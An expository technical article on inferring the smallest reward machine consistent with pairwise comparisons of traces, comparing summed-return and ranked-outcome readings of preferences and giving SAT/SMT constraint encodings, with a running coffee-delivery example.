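# Finding the smallest reward automaton that fits pairwise trace comparisons, using SAT, SMT and integer programming

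## Reward machines, traces and pairwise comparisons

A reward machine is a finite-state device that reads a record of events one at a time and outputs a number, the reward, at each step. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) call it daunting to write a reward machine by hand for a task with several stages.

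One way round the difficulty is to show a person two recorded behaviours at a time, ask which is better, and use a constraint solver to find the smallest reward machine that agrees with all the answers. The two closest works are *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023), which introduced the algorithm Remap, and *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024), which followed it with Quintic. In both, the learning program chooses its own questions and can also submit a finished machine to a teacher for checking. In the simpler setting where the comparisons are already given, much of the technique has to come from work on fitting machines to observed rewards.

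### Traces and machines

A label is a symbol for what happened at one step of a behaviour. In most of the literature, a label is the set of propositions, such as "at the office", that are true at that step, and a labelling function computes it from the raw state of the environment. Single letters are enough here. A trace is a finite sequence of labels. A prefix is any initial part of a trace, so cdcd has five prefixes: the empty trace, c, cd, cdc and cdcd.

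A deterministic finite automaton consists of a finite set of states U, an initial state u₀, and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for every pair of a state and a label. Because the next state is never in doubt, a trace drives the automaton along a single path, and two traces that begin alike follow the same path for as long as they agree. A reward machine is such an automaton with a reward function ρ on top. On a trace a₁a₂…aₙ it passes through the states

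uₜ = δ(uₜ₋₁, aₜ),

emits the number ρ(uₜ₋₁, aₜ) at step t, and thereby gives the whole trace the return

G = ρ(u₀, a₁) + ρ(u₁, a₂) + … + ρ(uₙ₋₁, aₙ).

Reinforcement learning often shrinks later rewards by a discount factor. Returns here carry no discount unless the text says so.

Published definitions differ in detail. In *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), the general machine outputs an entire reward function at each step, while a "simple reward machine" outputs a number. Only the simple kind is needed here. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), the reward depends on the state the machine leaves and the state it enters, and the machine has one accepting state and one rejecting state. The definition above is closest to the one in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments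 with Partially Known Semantics* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022), which also measures a machine's size by its number of states.

The difference that most affects a machine's size is whether its rewards are attached to transitions or states. A transition reward depends on both a state and the label read there, as in the formula for G, while a state reward depends only on the state entered. Automata theorists call these Mealy and Moore machines, respectively. Each can be converted into the other, but Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that transition rewards sometimes need fewer states to produce the same signal. Remap and Quintic both attach rewards to states. Quintic's sums also include the initial state's reward, but without discounting, this adds the same constant to every return and so cannot change any comparison.

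### Why the reward needs memory

Reward machines are useful when the value of an event depends on what came before it. Parac and colleagues use a standard test environment, a 12-by-9 grid of office floor, in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for visiting the coffee machine and then the office. Entering the office gives a reward of 1 if the agent has already fetched coffee and 0 if it has not, so the agent's position alone does not determine the reward. Rewards that depend on history in this way are called non-Markovian, and the machine's states record the part of the history that matters. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a reward that depends only on the current step never needs more than one state. A finite machine can distinguish histories only by regular patterns (sequences, loops, alternatives), so it cannot base the reward for an event on an unlimited count of earlier ones.

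A stripped-down version of the coffee task will serve as the running example. There are two labels: c, the agent picks up coffee, and d, the agent reaches the desk. A person has compared three traces and given two answers:

- cdcd is better than cd;
- cd is better than dc.

It is natural to guess that this person wants coffee on the desk, and the more often the better. A machine with two states, "empty-handed" (the initial one) and "carrying", pays 1 for each delivery:

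| State | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty-handed | c | carrying | 0 |
| empty-handed | d | empty-handed | 0 |
| carrying | c | carrying | 0 |
| carrying | d | empty-handed | 1 |

On cdcd the machine emits 0, 1, 0, 1, for a return of 2. On cd it emits 0, 1, for a return of 1. On dc the agent reaches the desk with nothing and only afterwards picks up a coffee, so the machine emits 0, 0 and the return is 0. Since 2 > 1 > 0, the machine reproduces both answers, provided that "better" means a larger return. (It could instead mean a better final outcome, which leads to a different problem.)

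A one-state machine cannot do the same. It gives reward x for every c and y for every d. The traces cd and dc each contain one c and one d, so both have the return x + y, and no choice of x and y ranks cd above dc. The second answer therefore requires a second state. The first answer concerns repeated deliveries but does not require a third state, because the rewards are summed outside the machine and no state has to count the deliveries.

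If rewards are attached to states, the machine needs three states to produce the same reward sequence. It needs separate states for "carrying" and "empty-handed". Entering either must give a reward of 0, so it needs a third state, "just delivered", to give the reward of 1.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

The practice of asking a teacher to compare traces rather than mark each one goes back in large part to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). In that paper, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots by showing people pairs of clips one to two seconds long. People typically answered in three to five seconds. They could also mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare, and pairs marked impossible to compare were left out of the data. Christiano and colleagues then fitted a neural network to predict rewards,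 so that the clip with the larger sum of predicted rewards was more likely to be preferred. The network computed each reward from the current observation and action, or from the last four observations in the Atari games, so it had little of the memory that a reward machine provides.

They found comparisons easier for people than scores "in some domains", and later work suggests that the qualification was needed. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, conclude that comparisons are generally easier to provide and less prone to bias and inconsistency. But *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a study in which 20 people judged the behaviour of simulated agents both ways and gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. On one task, where the two videos often looked nearly the same, a comparison took more than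 twice as long as a rating.

Consistency is therefore a better argument for comparisons than speed. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, observe that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people, whereas "this one is better than that one" is unambiguous. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings using both comparisons and ratings, with five experts assigned to each category of painting. Agreement between experts, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgments. The size of the gap may well differ for traces of robots or office errands.

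A comparison provides little information, at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits when there are three possible answers. Quintic's teacher, for example, returns 1, 0 or −1 for greater, equal or less. A comparison also doesn't determine the scale of the rewards. If the delivery machine gave a reward of 10 per delivery instead of 1, both answers in the running example would not change.

### What the solvers take in and give back

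Finding a small machine by hand works for two answers and soon stops working. Three kinds of general-purpose solver can take over.

A SAT solver takes a formula with true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or reports that none exist. Given "(x or y) and (not-x or y)", it might return y as true and x as false. If the user adds the condition "not-y", the formula becomes unsatisfiable, because the first clause now requires x to be true and the second requires it to be false. An "unsatisfiable" result covers every possible assignment, so a solver can be used to prove that a machine of a given size cannot exist. All known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case, though good heuristics often make them much faster in practice. Because a SAT solver has only true-or-false variables, the user must encode any numerical rewards with them.

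SMT-LIB, the initiative that maintains the field's common input language, defines satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) as checking whether logical formulas can be satisfied with respect to some background theory, such as arithmetic. An SMT solver can therefore handle logical conditions together with equations or inequalities. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) introduces SMT with a puzzle in which Alice in 10 years will be twice as old as Bob is now, and Bob in 22 years will be twice as old as Alice is now. Given a + 10 = 2b and b + 22 = 2a, the solver returns "sat" with a = 18 and b = 14. If the 22 is changed to 20, it returns "unsat" when ages must be whole numbers, but if fractions are allowed there is a solution, with Alice at 16⅔ and Bob at 13⅓. Rewards can likewise be restricted to integers or allowed to be fractions. A variant, MaxSMT, divides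 the conditions into compulsory and optional ones and satisfies as many of the optional ones as it can.

An integer-programming solver takes linear inequalities, a linear quantity to maximise or minimise, and a list of the variables that must be whole numbers. It returns the best values that satisfy all the inequalities, or reports that no values satisfy them or that the quantity can be improved without limit. For example, if x and y must be whole numbers with 2x + 2y ≤ 3, the solver returns 1 as the maximum of x + y, although fractions would allow 1.5. Logical conditions can also be written as inequalities. If x and y can only be 0 or 1, "x or y" becomes x + y ≥ 1. The user has to translate every logical condition this way, but in return gets a solver designed for optimisation.

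### The problem

The input is a finite set of labels and a finite list of comparisons, each consisting of two traces and an answer of better, worse or equal. A reward machine is consistent if it reproduces every answer on the list. The problem is to find a consistent machine with the fewest states, and any such machine is a solution if there are several. In the running example the minimum is two states, because no one-state machine is consistent and the two-state delivery machine is.

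Machines with few states are easier to check and can make policies easier to learn. A person can read a machine with two or three states and compare each state with the task they had in mind, which is impractical with forty. An agent that follows a reward machine chooses its action based on both the environment state and the machine state, so in its simplest form it stores one value for every combination of environment state, machine state and action. On the 12-by-9 office grid with four possible moves, that makes 432 values per machine state, or 864 for the two-state delivery machine and 3,024 for a machine with seven states. The difference in how much experience the agent needs can be smaller than these figures suggest, because a method by Toro Icarte and colleagues uses each step the agent takes to update the values for all machine states.

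The number of states also affects generalisation, which is how well the machine scores traces that nobody has compared. The three traces in the example have seven distinct prefixes between them, so a machine with one state per prefix could memorise any consistent set of answers about them. Its return for a new trace such as cdcdcd would depend on whatever values the solver happened to fill in. The delivery machine has too few states to memorise the answers this way, and it gives cdcdcd a return of 3. Parac and colleagues favour simplicity without counting states. They learn machines as logic programs and minimise the length of the program plus a penalty for each example it fails to cover.

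The smallest machine that fits the answers is not necessarily the right one. Another two-state machine gives no reward until the first c, then a reward of 1 for that step and every later one, whatever the label. Its returns are 4 for cdcd, 2 for cd and 1 for dc, so it fits both answers with the same number of states as the delivery machine. But an agent that maximised this reward could pick up one coffee and never take it to the desk. The delivery machine gives ccc a return of 0 and cd a return of 1, while this one gives them 3 and 2, so asking the person to compare ccc with cd would decide between the two machines.

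## What a preference between two traces asserts

Comparing ccc with cd decides between those two machines only if "better" means a larger return. The person might instead be judging each trace by how it ends, or by whether it is acceptable at all. The same answer gives a different constraint under each reading, so the size of the smallest machine that fits can also differ.

### Four ways to value a trace

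In the Quintic paper, Hsiung and colleagues attach a number L(q) to each state q of a deterministic automaton. They then add a valuation, a rule that turns the numbers met along a trace into a single value. The teacher prefers the trace with the higher value. Suppose trace v takes the machine through states p₀, p₁, …, pₘ and trace w takes it through q₀, q₁, …, qₙ, where p₀ and q₀ are both the initial state. Quintic supports four valuations:

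| Valuation | "v is better than w" means | cdcd | cd | dc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | L(p₀) + L(p₁) + … + L(pₘ) > L(q₀) + L(q₁) + … + L(qₙ) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Discounted sum | L(p₀) + γL(p₁) + … + γᵐL(pₘ) > L(q₀) + γL(q₁) + … + γⁿL(qₙ) | 1.47 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Product | L(p₀) × L(p₁) × … × L(pₘ) > L(q₀) × L(q₁) × … × L(qₙ) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Final class | L(pₘ) > L(qₙ) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last three columns apply each valuation to the three-state delivery machine, in which "just delivered" has the number 1 and the other two states have 0. For the product, these numbers are 2 and 1 instead. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The first three valuations reproduce both answers in the running example. The final class does not, because cdcd and cd both end with a delivery and tie.

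All four valuations can be computed one label at a time. When a label is added to the trace, the sum adds the new state's number, the discounted sum adds that number multiplied by γ once for every label so far, the product multiplies by it, and the final class replaces the old value with it. Hsiung and colleagues fix the value of the empty trace at 0 for the two sums and at 1 for the product. This also fixes the initial state's number, so a one-state Quintic machine would give every trace a sum of 0.

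Sum valuations, with or without discounting, match the returns of reward machines, and product valuations suit automata that model the probability of a sequence. Hsiung and colleagues argue for learning all the valuations from comparisons because exact values can be hard to collect, especially for rare behaviours or ones that would endanger a user.

The earlier Remap paper used only the final class. In it, Hsiung and colleagues consider sequences that fall into ordered classes, such as vehicle manoeuvres that are safe, risky, dangerous or fatal. Adding up such classes makes little sense, since several safe manoeuvres don't make a later fatal one acceptable. The comparisons can also come from sources other than individual people. Hsiung and colleagues suggest ranking drivers' responses to debris on the road by how often each occurs in dashcam footage.

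An answer of "equal" is more informative under the final class, where it shows that two states have the same output, than under a sum, where it shows only that two totals agree. With a sum, Quintic sometimes has to guess which of the individual rewards agree.

Remap finally converts its automaton into a reward machine, which emits the class of the trace so far at every step. A reinforcement-learning agent adds up these outputs, and the totals may not agree with the comparisons. For example, a Remap teacher with the three-state delivery machine in mind would call cdcd and cd equal, but an agent would collect 2 from the first and 1 from the second.

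From here on, the summed-return reading is the assumption that the better trace has the larger return, and the ranked-outcome reading is the assumption that the better trace ends in a higher-ranked state.

### Outcomes that cannot be put in a line

Ranks can be partially ordered, so two different ranks may have no order between them. In *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rahmani and Fu (2025) define an automaton whose states have such ranks. If two traces end in states of the same rank, they are equally good. If one rank is above the other, the trace with the higher rank is better. Otherwise the traces are incomparable.

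Their example is a garden in which a bee robot with a limited battery pollinates tulips (t), daisies (d) and orchids (o). The owner distinguishes four outcomes:

- p₁: tulips first, then at least one other type, as in td;
- p₂: two types, starting with daisies or orchids, as in dt;
- p₃: only tulips, as in t;
- p₄: only daisies, only orchids, or nothing, as in d.

The owner puts p₁ at the top and p₄ at the bottom but does not rank p₂ against p₃. So td is better than dt and t, which are both better than d, but dt and t are incomparable. The automaton needs six states for these four ranks, because three situations (nothing yet, only daisies so far, only orchids so far) share the rank p₄ but can lead to different outcomes later.

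The garden first appeared in work on planning. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) explains that the owner favours tulips because they have the shortest lives. It gives two reasons for allowing incomparable outcomes. People may have to decide with limited information and time, or the outcomes may lack a common basis for comparison, as when someone weighs harm to one person against saving several lives.

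Calling two traces incomparable is different from calling them equal. An owner who is indifferent between two tours of the garden will prefer either one once it improves slightly, while an owner who cannot compare them may still be unable to. Rahmani and Fu therefore treat "equal" and "better" as transitive when they infer answers that nobody gave, but they do not treat "incomparable" that way. They also require the learned automaton to reproduce every "incomparable" answer, whereas Christiano and colleagues dropped the pairs that people marked as impossible to compare.

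In *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2026), automata read two infinite sequences side by side and accept if the player prefers the second. Because they don't rank each sequence separately, they allow preferences that run in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. Bruyère and colleagues point out that such conflicts can arise when someone trades off cost, performance and reliability one pair at a time. Under the other readings in this section that first give each trace a value or a rank, no machine of any size is consistent with a list of answers that contains a circle.

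### Preferences that respect a set of acceptable traces

Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, want to learn which traces count as doing a task correctly, and they use comparisons as partial evidence. Let φ(v) be 1 if trace v is acceptable and 0 if it is not. A preference order is membership-respecting if

φ(w) ≤ φ(v) whenever v is at least as good as w.

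If each trace is either acceptable or not, "v is better than w" excludes only the case where w is acceptable and v is not. Both traces may be acceptable, or neither. "Equal" means that both are acceptable or neither is, and "incomparable" adds no constraint.

The membership-respecting definition is weaker than a ranked-outcome reading with two ranks, "acceptable" and "unacceptable". With two ranks, "better" would mean that one trace is acceptable and the other is not, so a chain of three traces, each better than the next, would be impossible. The membership-respecting definition allows chains of any length. But Shah and colleagues observe that every preference order respects membership in the set of all traces, and also in the empty set. A one-state automaton that accepts everything therefore fits any list of comparisons, so comparisons alone never require a second state. To avoid this problem,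 Shah and colleagues also ask the teacher to label some traces as acceptable or unacceptable.

They prefer not to rely on labels alone because people make more mistakes when labelling traces than when comparing them. The definition also covers a teacher who compares traces by a total, such as the length of a path through a maze. If the acceptable paths are those of length at most δ, then a preference for shorter paths respects membership for any δ.

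### How many states each reading needs

The counts in the next table follow from the definitions, which attach rewards (or factors, for the product) to transitions and ranks to states. The second column is for the running example, and the third is for a chain of traces b, bb, bbb and so on up to n copies of b, with each trace better than the one before.

| Reading | cdcd better than cd better than dc | Chain of n traces |
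|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 1 |
| Discounted sum | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 2 | 1 |
| Final class | 3 | n |
| Membership-respecting | 1 | 1 |

In the running example, the sum and the product both need two states, because under either one a one-state machine gives cd and dc the same return. The discounted sum needs only one state, because discounting makes the order of events matter. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 for each c and 0 for each d, and the discounted sum multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ⁻¹. Then cdcd has a return of 1 + γ², cd has 1, and dc has γ, since its coffee comes a step later. For any γ between 0 and 1, this reproduces both answers.

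Under the ranked-outcome reading, the three traces have to end in three differently ranked states. Three states are also enough:

| State | Next state on c | Next state on d | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (initial) | 2 | 2 | lowest |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | highest |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | middle |

The trace cdcd ends in state 2, cd in state 3 and dc in state 1. The machine is a poor model of the task because picking up one coffee and stopping earns the highest rank. Working through the possible transitions shows that every other three-state solution has a similar fault, giving its highest rank to the empty trace, to c alone or to d alone. A machine that ranks traces by the number of deliveries, up to a maximum of two, needs five states: an empty-handed state and a carrying state for no deliveries, another such pair for one delivery, and a final state for two or more.

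In the chain of b's, a one-state machine with a reward of 1 for every b gives the n traces returns of 1, 2, …, n. Under the ranked-outcome reading, the n traces must end in n differently ranked states. A loop of n states is enough, with the longest trace ending back at the initial state. If the person also ranks b above the empty trace, the minimum becomes n + 1 states.

So the ranked-outcome reading can need many more states than the summed-return reading. The opposite never happens, provided that the ranks form a single ladder, the sum has no discount and the rewards are on transitions. Take any machine that fits the answers under the ranked-outcome reading, and number its ranks so that r(u) is larger for better states. Keep its states and transitions, and make each transition pay the change in rank:

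ρ(u, a) = r(δ(u, a)) − r(u).

Along a trace that visits u₀, u₁, …, uₙ, the return is

G = [r(u₁) − r(u₀)] + [r(u₂) − r(u₁)] + … + [r(uₙ) − r(uₙ₋₁)] = r(uₙ) − r(u₀).

The sum telescopes, so the intermediate ranks cancel. Every trace starts at u₀, so r(u₀) is the same for all of them, and ordering the traces by return is the same as ordering them by final rank. The new machine fits every answer with the same number of states.

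A finite list of "better", "worse" and "equal" answers therefore fits both readings or neither. If a machine fits the list under the ranked-outcome reading, the telescoping construction produces one that fits it under the sum reading. If a machine fits the list under the sum reading, its returns order the traces consistently, and a machine with one state per prefix can rank the traces in that order. The readings differ in how many states the answers require and in what they imply about traces that nobody has compared.

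*RLAF* (2025) combines the two readings in a training method. It gets its preferences from a finite automaton and trains a reward function so that the preferred behaviour in each pair has the larger discounted sum. The penalty for a pair is max(0, m − D), where D is the preferred behaviour's sum minus the other's and m is the margin that D should reach. The reward function takes the automaton's state as an input, so it has the memory that the telescoping construction requires. But *RLAF* discounts its sums, and the construction does not work in general with discounting.

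### Where the telescoping argument fails

With a discount factor γ, the closest equivalent is to reward each transition with γ times the new rank minus the old one. The return of a trace with n labels then telescopes to γⁿr(uₙ) − r(u₀). Traces of equal length are still ordered by their ranks, but for traces of different lengths, the factor γⁿ can reverse the order or break a tie.

No other choice of rewards makes the argument work in general. Consider three answers about a single label: b is better than bb, b is equal to bbb, and bb is equal to bbbb. Two alternating states fit them under the ranked-outcome reading, and without discounting so do alternating rewards of 1 and −1. With discounting, let rᵢ be the reward for the i-th b. The first answer requires r₂ to be negative. The second requires γr₂ + γ²r₃ = 0, so r₃ = −r₂/γ, and the third likewise gives r₄ = −r₃/γ. These three rewards are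 all different, and with only one label each state gives only one reward, so the machine needs at least three states. If the alternation continued forever, the rewards would have to grow in magnitude by a factor of 1/γ at every step, which is impossible for a finite machine.

State rewards cause a different problem because they depend only on the state the machine enters, while a change in rank also depends on the state it leaves. Suppose b is better than the empty trace, and b, bb and bbb are equal, so that only the first b matters. Two ranked states ("before the first b" and "after it") are enough, and so is a two-state machine with transition rewards that gives 1 for the first b and 0 afterwards. With state rewards, the first b must enter a state with a positive reward, and the second and third must enter states with a reward of 0. If there are only two states, the second b must lead back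 to the initial state, and the third then enters the rewarded state again, so a third state is necessary.

No reward machine of any size can reproduce the answer that dt and t are incomparable, because it gives each trace a single sum, and any two numbers are equal or one is larger. Two sums are enough for the garden. Outcome p₁ gets the pair (1, 1), p₂ gets (1, 0), p₃ gets (0, 1) and p₄ gets (0, 0), and one trace is better than another if it is at least as high on both numbers and higher on at least one. The telescoping construction then works for each number separately. Rahmani and colleagues take a related approach in planning, turning a partially ordered preference into a problem with several objectives.

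### What a running total can count

The gap in the number of states reflects a difference in expressive power. Under the ranked-outcome reading, the traces better than a given trace w are those that end in certain states of a finite automaton. They therefore form a regular set, meaning one that a finite automaton can recognise. Each rank is a regular set for the same reason.

Under the summed-return reading, the set can be non-regular. Michaliszyn and Otop (2024), in *Deterministic Weighted Automata under Partial Observability*, give an example with a single state and rewards of −1 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c. The traces with a return above 0 are those that contain more c's than a's. No finite automaton recognises this set. Because such an automaton has finitely many states, it must reach the same state after i a's as after j a's, for some i < j. If j c's are then added to each trace, the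 first has more c's than a's and the second does not, but the automaton ends in the same state on both, so it accepts both or rejects both.

The example needs both positive and negative rewards. If no reward is negative, a total that passes a fixed threshold stays above it, and a finite automaton only has to track the total up to that point. The set of traces with at least k deliveries is therefore regular for every k, although the automaton that recognises it grows with k.

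Michaliszyn and Otop also show that thresholds on sums can define every regular set, leaving aside the empty trace. But thresholds cannot define some sets that depend on counting. Two examples are the set of traces with more c's than a's or more c's than b's, and the set of traces with as many a's as b's between every pair of c's. A reward machine's transitions cannot depend on its running total, so it cannot check one count and then start another.

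Discounting complicates the comparison. *Comparator automata in quantitative verification* (2018 version) studies automata that read two infinite sequences of rewards side by side and decide which has the larger discounted sum. It proves that such an automaton exists if the weight of a reward shrinks by a whole-number factor at each step, as with γ = 1/2, and that none exists if the factor is a fraction such as 3/2 (γ = 2/3).

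Assuming ranked outcomes is riskier in practice than assuming undiscounted sums. If a person weighs deliveries against spillages, a learner that assumes ranked outcomes can fit any finite list of their answers, but it may need a larger machine each time the traces get longer and will never find the right one. A learner that assumes undiscounted sums does not have this problem when the person instead ranks outcomes on a single scale.

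### Finding out which reading a person uses

No finite list of answers can prove which reading is correct, because any list that fits one also fits the other, but a series of answers can make one reading implausible. In the delivery example, one could ask the person to compare cd, cdcd, cdcdcd and so on. If the person always prefers the longer trace, the ranked-outcome machine needs another rank for each new trace, while the two-state delivery machine still fits. If the answers settle at "equal", the person is probably judging the outcome, such as whether there is coffee on the desk.

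Another test is to add the same ending to both traces. Adding a d to cdcd and to cd makes both finish with an empty-handed visit to the desk. The delivery machine still gives them returns of 2 and 1, but someone who looks only at the final situation, and doesn't count cups, should call them equal. In general, once two traces have brought a machine to the same state, any common continuation preserves the difference between their undiscounted returns but gives them the same final rank.

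*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes a psychology experiment of this kind, in which people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. Later they repeated this, but kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most of them still found painful. They then chose which experience to repeat. The longer one involves more total pain but ends more mildly, so choosing it would be evidence against the idea that people judge by total pain. The experiment was one of three that first demonstrated the peak-end rule, which says that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end.

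The rule may not carry over to robots fetching coffee. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* notes that the classic demonstrations involved intense experiences such as invasive endoscopy and labour pain. It cites a study of ordinary days in three national samples, where people's average feeling, weighted by duration, best predicted how they rated a day, and endings hardly mattered. Quintic's four valuations do not include this average, which differs from a sum because an extra hour that is only mildly pleasant raises the sum but can lower the average.

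The most direct evidence on comparisons of paths comes from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). Participants watched a vehicle that loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. If the goal is five moves away, a path that spends three moves going away from it and picks up a coin totals −2, while a path that spends three moves going towards it totals −3. Under the summed-return reading, people should prefer the first path, but the second ends two moves from the goal instead of eight.

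Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare the plain sum with alternatives that take this into account. One of them, the change in expected return, adds the value of the final position to the sum and subtracts the value of the starting position. A position's value is the highest average total obtainable from there. This measure combines the two readings by adding a rating of where the path ends to the total so far. If there are no other coins to collect, it gives the first path −2 + 42 − 45 = −5 and the second −3 + 48 − 45 = 0. In environments without randomness, it is equivalent to judging a path by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. They cite earlier work in which this kind of model fitted people's preferences better than the plain sum did. In one of their own experiments, untrained participants followed it more closely than participants trained to use the plain sum followed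 the sum.

They also tested whether the wording of the question matters, with nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly but statistically significantly towards the plain sum. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on how well answers matched the decision-based model. Training had a clearer effect. After each group of ten people learned to calculate one of the two quantities, their answers moved significantly towards it. But answers from the group trained on sums produced worse reward functions than answers from the untrained group, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of identifying rewards from sums. None of their questions asked only how a path ends, so they did not test a wording for collecting ranked outcomes.

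## Constraints for a fixed number of states

To test whether any machine with k states reproduces a fixed list of comparisons, we represent an unknown k-state machine with variables and require their values to satisfy a set of constraints. If a solver finds such values, they define a machine consistent with the list. If it proves that none exist, k is too small. The constraints below assume that rewards are attached to transitions and that traces are compared by the sum of their rewards.

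### The unknowns

We number the states from 1 to k, with state 1 as the initial state, and collect every distinct prefix of the traces in the comparisons. The running example has seven prefixes: the empty trace ε, c, d, cd, dc, cdc and cdcd. There are four families of variables.

| Variable | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| d(p,a,q) | true or false | reading label a in state p leads to state q |
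| x(u,q) | true or false | prefix u ends in state q |
| r(p,a) | number | the reward for reading a in state p |
| V(u) | number | the return of prefix u |

The variable d always has three arguments, which distinguishes it from the label d. The d and r variables describe the machine. They determine the x and V variables, which the encoding includes because the comparisons are about whole traces. Traces with a common prefix share the x and V variables for that prefix. For example, V(cd) is both the return of the trace cd and the subtotal halfway through cdcd.

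### The constraints

1. One successor: for every state p and label a, exactly one of d(p,a,1), …, d(p,a,k) is true.
2. One state per prefix: x(ε,1) is true, and for every prefix u, exactly one of x(u,1), …, x(u,k) is true.
3. Propagation: for every prefix ua (a prefix u followed by one more label a) and all states p and q, if x(u,p) and d(p,a,q) are true, then x(ua,q) is true.
4. Returns: V(ε) = 0, and for every prefix ua and state p, if x(u,p) is true, then V(ua) = V(u) + r(p,a).
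5. Comparisons: "v is better than w" becomes V(v) > V(w), "worse" becomes V(v) < V(w), and "equal" becomes V(v) = V(w).

The fourth rule adds up the rewards. Its condition "if x(u,p) is true" is a guard, so the equation applies only when p is the state where u ends. Each prefix ua has k such equations, exactly one of which is active. An SMT solver accepts guarded equations directly, but SAT and integer programming solvers need them translated.

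Small changes to the fourth rule cover two of the variants from earlier sections. For a discounted sum, the update becomes V(ua) = V(u) + γⁿr(p,a), where n is the length of u. If γ is fixed in advance, γⁿ is a constant. For state rewards, the rule becomes "if x(ua,q) is true, then V(ua) = V(u) + r(q)".

### The same system for ranked outcomes

Under the ranked-outcome reading, each state q has a rank L(q) instead of rewards on its transitions. The fourth rule changes to:

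- for every compared trace v and state q, if x(v,q) is true, then V(v) = L(q).

V(v) is now the rank of the state where v ends, and the other rules stay the same. Nothing accumulates along the trace, so only complete traces need a V. A machine with k states has at most k different ranks, so L(q), the rank of state q, can be a whole number from 1 to k.

The running example needs three different ranks, so its system has no solution for k = 2. For k = 3, the machine in the previous section is a solution, with L(1) = 1, L(3) = 2 and L(2) = 3.

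A "better" answer forces the two traces into different states, because a state has only one rank. Similar constraints appear in methods that infer reward machines from an agent's behaviour without seeing rewards. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), if the agent acts differently in the same place after two histories, those histories must end in different machine states. In the notation used here, x(u,q) and x(u′,q) cannot both be true for any q. One such pair rules out a one-state machine. Shehab and colleagues use the same kind of constraint to find the transitions with a SAT solver, together with the labelling function, and leave the reward function to a separate second step.

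For ranked comparisons, the two traces in each pair must reach different states, and the ranking of those states must be consistent across pairs. Suppose v is better than w, and w′ is better than v′. If a machine sends v and v′ to one state and w and w′ to another, it separates both pairs, but the first state would have to rank both above and below the second. The L variables exclude such machines.

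*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* also has an optional "non-stuttering" constraint, which requires d(q,a,q) to be true whenever d(p,a,q) is, so that repeating a label never changes the state. The delivery machine satisfies this constraint, but the three-state ranked machine does not, since c takes it from state 1 to state 2 and a second c takes it back. Checking the cases shows that no three-state machine satisfying the constraint fits the running example under the ranked-outcome reading. The constraint is only safe if repetition is irrelevant to the task. If a person ranks bb above b, no non-stuttering machine of any size can fit that comparison, because both traces end in the same state.

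### Where the encoding comes from

Most of these constraints predate their use with comparisons. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) let an agent explore while it maintains a guess at the reward machine. Each episode produces a sequence of labels and the reward received at every step. If the guessed machine would have given different rewards, the algorithm stores the episode and looks for a smallest machine that reproduces every stored reward sequence. For each k, they want a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a consistent machine with k states exists, and whose satisfying values are enough to build one. Verginis and colleagues reuse this approach for agents with unreliable sensors.

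Neider, Gaglione and colleagues, in *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment*, write the formula out. Their rules for transitions and prefixes are essentially the first three above, but they handle rewards differently. In their example, an agent in an office must visit locations b, d and c in that order. It receives 100 for finishing, −50 for reaching c too early and −10 for every visit to g. For the labels b, g, d, c, the record would therefore show the rewards 0, −10, 0, 100. Because only finitely many different rewards appear in the data, Neider and colleagues can use a true-or-false variable o(p,a,r), meaning "reading a in state p gives the reward r". Exactly one r is allowed for each state and label. If the record shows reward r when label a follows prefix u, the constraint is:

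- for every state p, if x(u,p) is true, then o(p,a,r) is true.

The formula has no unknown numbers and no running totals, so a SAT solver can handle it directly.

Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this formula is correct. Their lemma states that if a solver finds satisfying values, the machine read off from them reproduces every recorded reward sequence. The proof goes through the prefixes from shortest to longest and maintains two claims about each prefix u:

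- x(u,q) is true for the state q that the machine actually reaches on u;
- the machine's rewards along u match the record.

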